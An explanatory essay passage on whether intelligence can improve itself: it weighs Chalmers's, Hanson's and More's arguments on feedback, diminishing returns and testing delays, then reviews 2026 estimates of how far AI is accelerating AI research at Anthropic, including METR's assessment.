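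Chalmers also distinguished between methods of producing intelligence that people can easily improve and methods that they cannot. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine it step by step to produce geniuses, at least without something like genetic engineering. If the tenfold learner owed her ability to a lucky combination of genes, her existence would not show anyone how to produce a person with twice her ability, whereas an implant would at least give engineers a design to work on.

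### How long a round takes

The multiplier does not determine how long each round takes. If each round is a human generation of 25 years, ten rounds take 250 years. If each round is a new device that takes five years to develop, ten rounds take 50 years. At k = 1.1, the total gain after ten rounds is 159 units in both cases.

If the starting level is 100, that gain brings intelligence to 259. Spread over 250 years, the growth is about 0.4 per cent a year, and over 50 years it is about 1.9 per cent. Neither rate of growth would look like an explosion to people living through it, though the feedback condition holds in both cases. Either the feedback definition or the rate definition can be met without the other. A line of people could improve themselves without limit while technology changed at an ordinary pace, and a single enhancement given to everyone could cause rapid change for a time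 without leading to a second enhancement.

The process could become very fast if each round also took less time than the last. Chalmers described a machine that needs two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor does the same work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so there would be infinitely many generations within that period if no physical limit prevented it. He called the increase in speed a speed explosion and noted that either a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other.

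Human generations cannot shorten in this way, because a child with brilliant parents takes as long to grow up as any other child. Devices could improve faster, but the time needed to test them limits the speedup.

### When improvements get harder

Hanson objected in 1998 that people often assume an engineer would find each further 1 per cent gain in her own intelligence as hard as the last. On that assumption, if the first gain took her a year, she would double her intelligence in about 50 years, double it again in the next 25, and become infinitely intelligent after 101 years in total.

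Now suppose that the easiest improvements come first and each task is 2 per cent harder than the one before. The first doubling of her capacity takes about 100 years and the next about 200. Each 1 per cent gain still leads to another, but each takes longer than the last. If a round is defined as a fixed number of years, k is below 1 because the percentage gain shrinks from round to round, but this is not so if a round is one redesign, since each redesign still adds 1 per cent.

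Later research supports the evidence Hanson gave from schooling, factories and chip design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. But Hanson accepted that changing minds directly might bring spurts of growth while easy changes remained.

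Chalmers also thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubted they would prevent an explosion. He expected a 10 per cent increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. He argued that even among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability can have enormous results. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

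The example shows that a designer's ability can matter a great deal to one invention, but it doesn't show that the invention makes the next designer proportionately better. Hanson's evidence on chips suggests it need not. The strongest point in Chalmers's favour is that nobody has ever made a large direct improvement to human design ability, so the history of schools and tools may be a poor guide to what would follow one.

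### More's surge

Max More expected a "surge" instead of a singularity. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone much smarter. He saw no reason why an artificial mind of the same level should do better just because it was artificial. A faster mind would save time, but a community of researchers can also save time by dividing up the work. He thought faster thinking would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. Minds able to improve themselves might also prefer to do something else.

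More agreed that a superintelligence should find it easier to build a still greater one, just as people are better placed to build a superintelligence than any other animal is. But he thought great improvements might take years, decades or centuries, which would be fast by historical standards but not sudden. Such a surge could meet the feedback definition, though he did not call it a "singularity" because he reserved that word for a sudden break.

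His argument about experiments is especially relevant to brain implants. Suppose a new implant takes five years to develop, half for design and half for testing in patients. Designers who worked ten times as fast would cut the total to 2.75 years. Even if they designed it instantly, testing would still take two and a half years, because faster design doesn't make patients' brains heal or adapt any faster. Chislenko had warned in 1998 that safety requirements would also slow the automatic evolution of software for uses such as heart transplants.

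Smarter designers could avoid some of the delay caused by testing by choosing better experiments and having fewer failures. If nine out of ten prototypes fail in testing today, a designer who can tell in advance which one will work may save more time than one who only thinks faster. But someone still has to test that prototype, and a short trial cannot show that an implant meant to serve people for life will stay safe that long.

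The need for cooperation, which More also stressed, would slow the self-improving line too, because each generation would have to persuade surgeons, regulators and volunteers. These people might not be able to judge the design themselves and would have reason to be cautious. Chalmers listed resource limits and deliberate prevention among the things that could stop an explosion, and thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, or a motive to prevent it.

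### Does knowing more help to design the next enhancement?

Chalmers restated his argument in terms of two capacities to avoid relying on a single quantity called intelligence. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more G. The second, H, is a capacity people care about that tends to rise with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H might be some kind of reasoning. An explosion in G would bring an explosion in H, even if H contributed nothing to G's growth.

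Knowledge capacity could be either. The case for treating it as G is that an implant involves neuroscience, electronics, materials, immunology and surgery. No ordinary engineer knows all of these fields, but the tenfold learner could. She might see that a coating from one field would solve a problem in another, without needing months of meetings to find out whether it was possible.

This advantage soon runs out, however. Suppose that designing an implant draws on 30 specialisms. With ten times the learning speed of a specialist, she can master about 40 fields in a career, including all 30. A successor with ten times her capacity could master 400, but 370 of them would have nothing to do with implants, so the second gain in breadth would hardly help with the design, although the first helped a great deal. If breadth were all that each generation gained, k would fall close to zero once one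 person could master every relevant field.

To raise her learning speed again, she would also need to understand how the brain turns experience into lasting memory, well enough to change the process safely. This is the most important knowledge for the task, and nobody has it. If she read every published paper, she would reach the limit of what is known sooner than anyone else, but after that she would have to do experiments.

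More knowledge could still keep improvement from slowing down. If the number of specialisms behind an implant keeps growing, as Jones's work on the burden of knowledge would suggest, each generation may need greater breadth just to make the same progress as the last. The third part of knowledge capacity, the ability to apply what one knows, is a more plausible G, because being better at finding useful connections would help with every new design. The gains would probably die away if successive enhancements improved only storage and learning speed, but they might not if the enhancements also improved the use of knowledge. Nobody has measured k for any human enhancement.

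### The loop in which AI helps build AI

The loop for which some measurements exist is the one in AI development. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop their successors. If a better system speeds up that research, the next one arrives sooner. Researchers often call this recursive self-improvement, though some reserve the term for a process that needs no people.

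Cunningham and colleagues divided the loop into three parts:

- how much AI research gets done when AI becomes more capable
- how much that research improves algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a system to a given standard
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are more efficient

The strength of the loop is the product of the three responses. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with the number of researchers and computers held fixed. One estimate measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On that estimate, which uses rough figures for the other two responses, a one-point rise on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate.

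The actual rise has probably been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scored 16 points more than the model the company released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said that AI had recently made them about four times as productive, which would be a gain of about 9 per cent per point. On these figures, the strength of the loop is about 0.56, so a gain of one point would lead to a further 0.56 of a point, and the total after all later gains would be about 2.3 points.

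This number is similar to k but not identical. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers keep working even if the loop is weak, so below the threshold growth slows but does not stop. They also use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a much stricter condition than the feedback definition sets.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it very likely too high. People's work is also only part of what research needs, so total research effort rises by less than their productivity. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while by one estimate they cited it grows tenfold. If that were right and research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per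 cent would exceed it. They thought the response had been growing stronger and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Newer measurements

More direct evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast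 as before.

Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests were treated, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

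A doubled pace shows that AI is probably speeding up AI research, but not that the loop sustains itself. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration, but computing was still growing, and the threshold concerns what would happen if that growth stopped. The doubling could also be a one-off jump to a new steady rate. To show self-sustaining feedback, researchers would have to find that the pace keeps rising as models improve, by more than growth in staff and computing can explain.

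Estimates by Anthropic's staff suggest that something limits the feedback loop. In informal polls, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but that the company's progress had only doubled. One possible reason for the gap is that a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR gave these polls little weight. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

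Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached it, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. Before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. The threshold measures speed, so reaching it would not by itself show that k is 1 or more.

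Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loop might improve only a narrow range of abilities. An algorithm's efficiency is easy to check, so AI could become very good at designing efficient algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode without an explosion in many kinds of H. Progress could also come in spurts. If AI speeds up only one part of training, and that part already runs at half the best possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double before the other parts limit further progress.

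### Intelligence amplification, AI or both

Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and people still directed the work. Across the industry, people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The researchers do more with the tool than they could without it, so this is intelligence amplification in Engelbart's sense, where the person and the tools form one system.

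But it is the AI that improves from one round to the next. The people using it need not become more capable, just as the assisted researcher need not. Whether the loop is one of amplification or of machine improvement with human help therefore depends on whether we count the researcher and her assistant as one thinker. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises the same difficulty by asking what the "self" in "self-improvement" is.

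METR estimates that Anthropic would lose a large part of its speed without AI. Without people, progress might stop. Even Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and as it does, calling the process amplification of human researchers will become less accurate.

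A loop of this kind could still eventually raise people's knowledge capacity. If AI systems became good enough at biology and engineering, they might design the implant that human researchers have not managed to build. Knowledge capacity would then be an H, rising because some other capacity exploded. The feedback would produce the tenfold learner, but she would become part of it only if she could improve on the systems that designed her implant.
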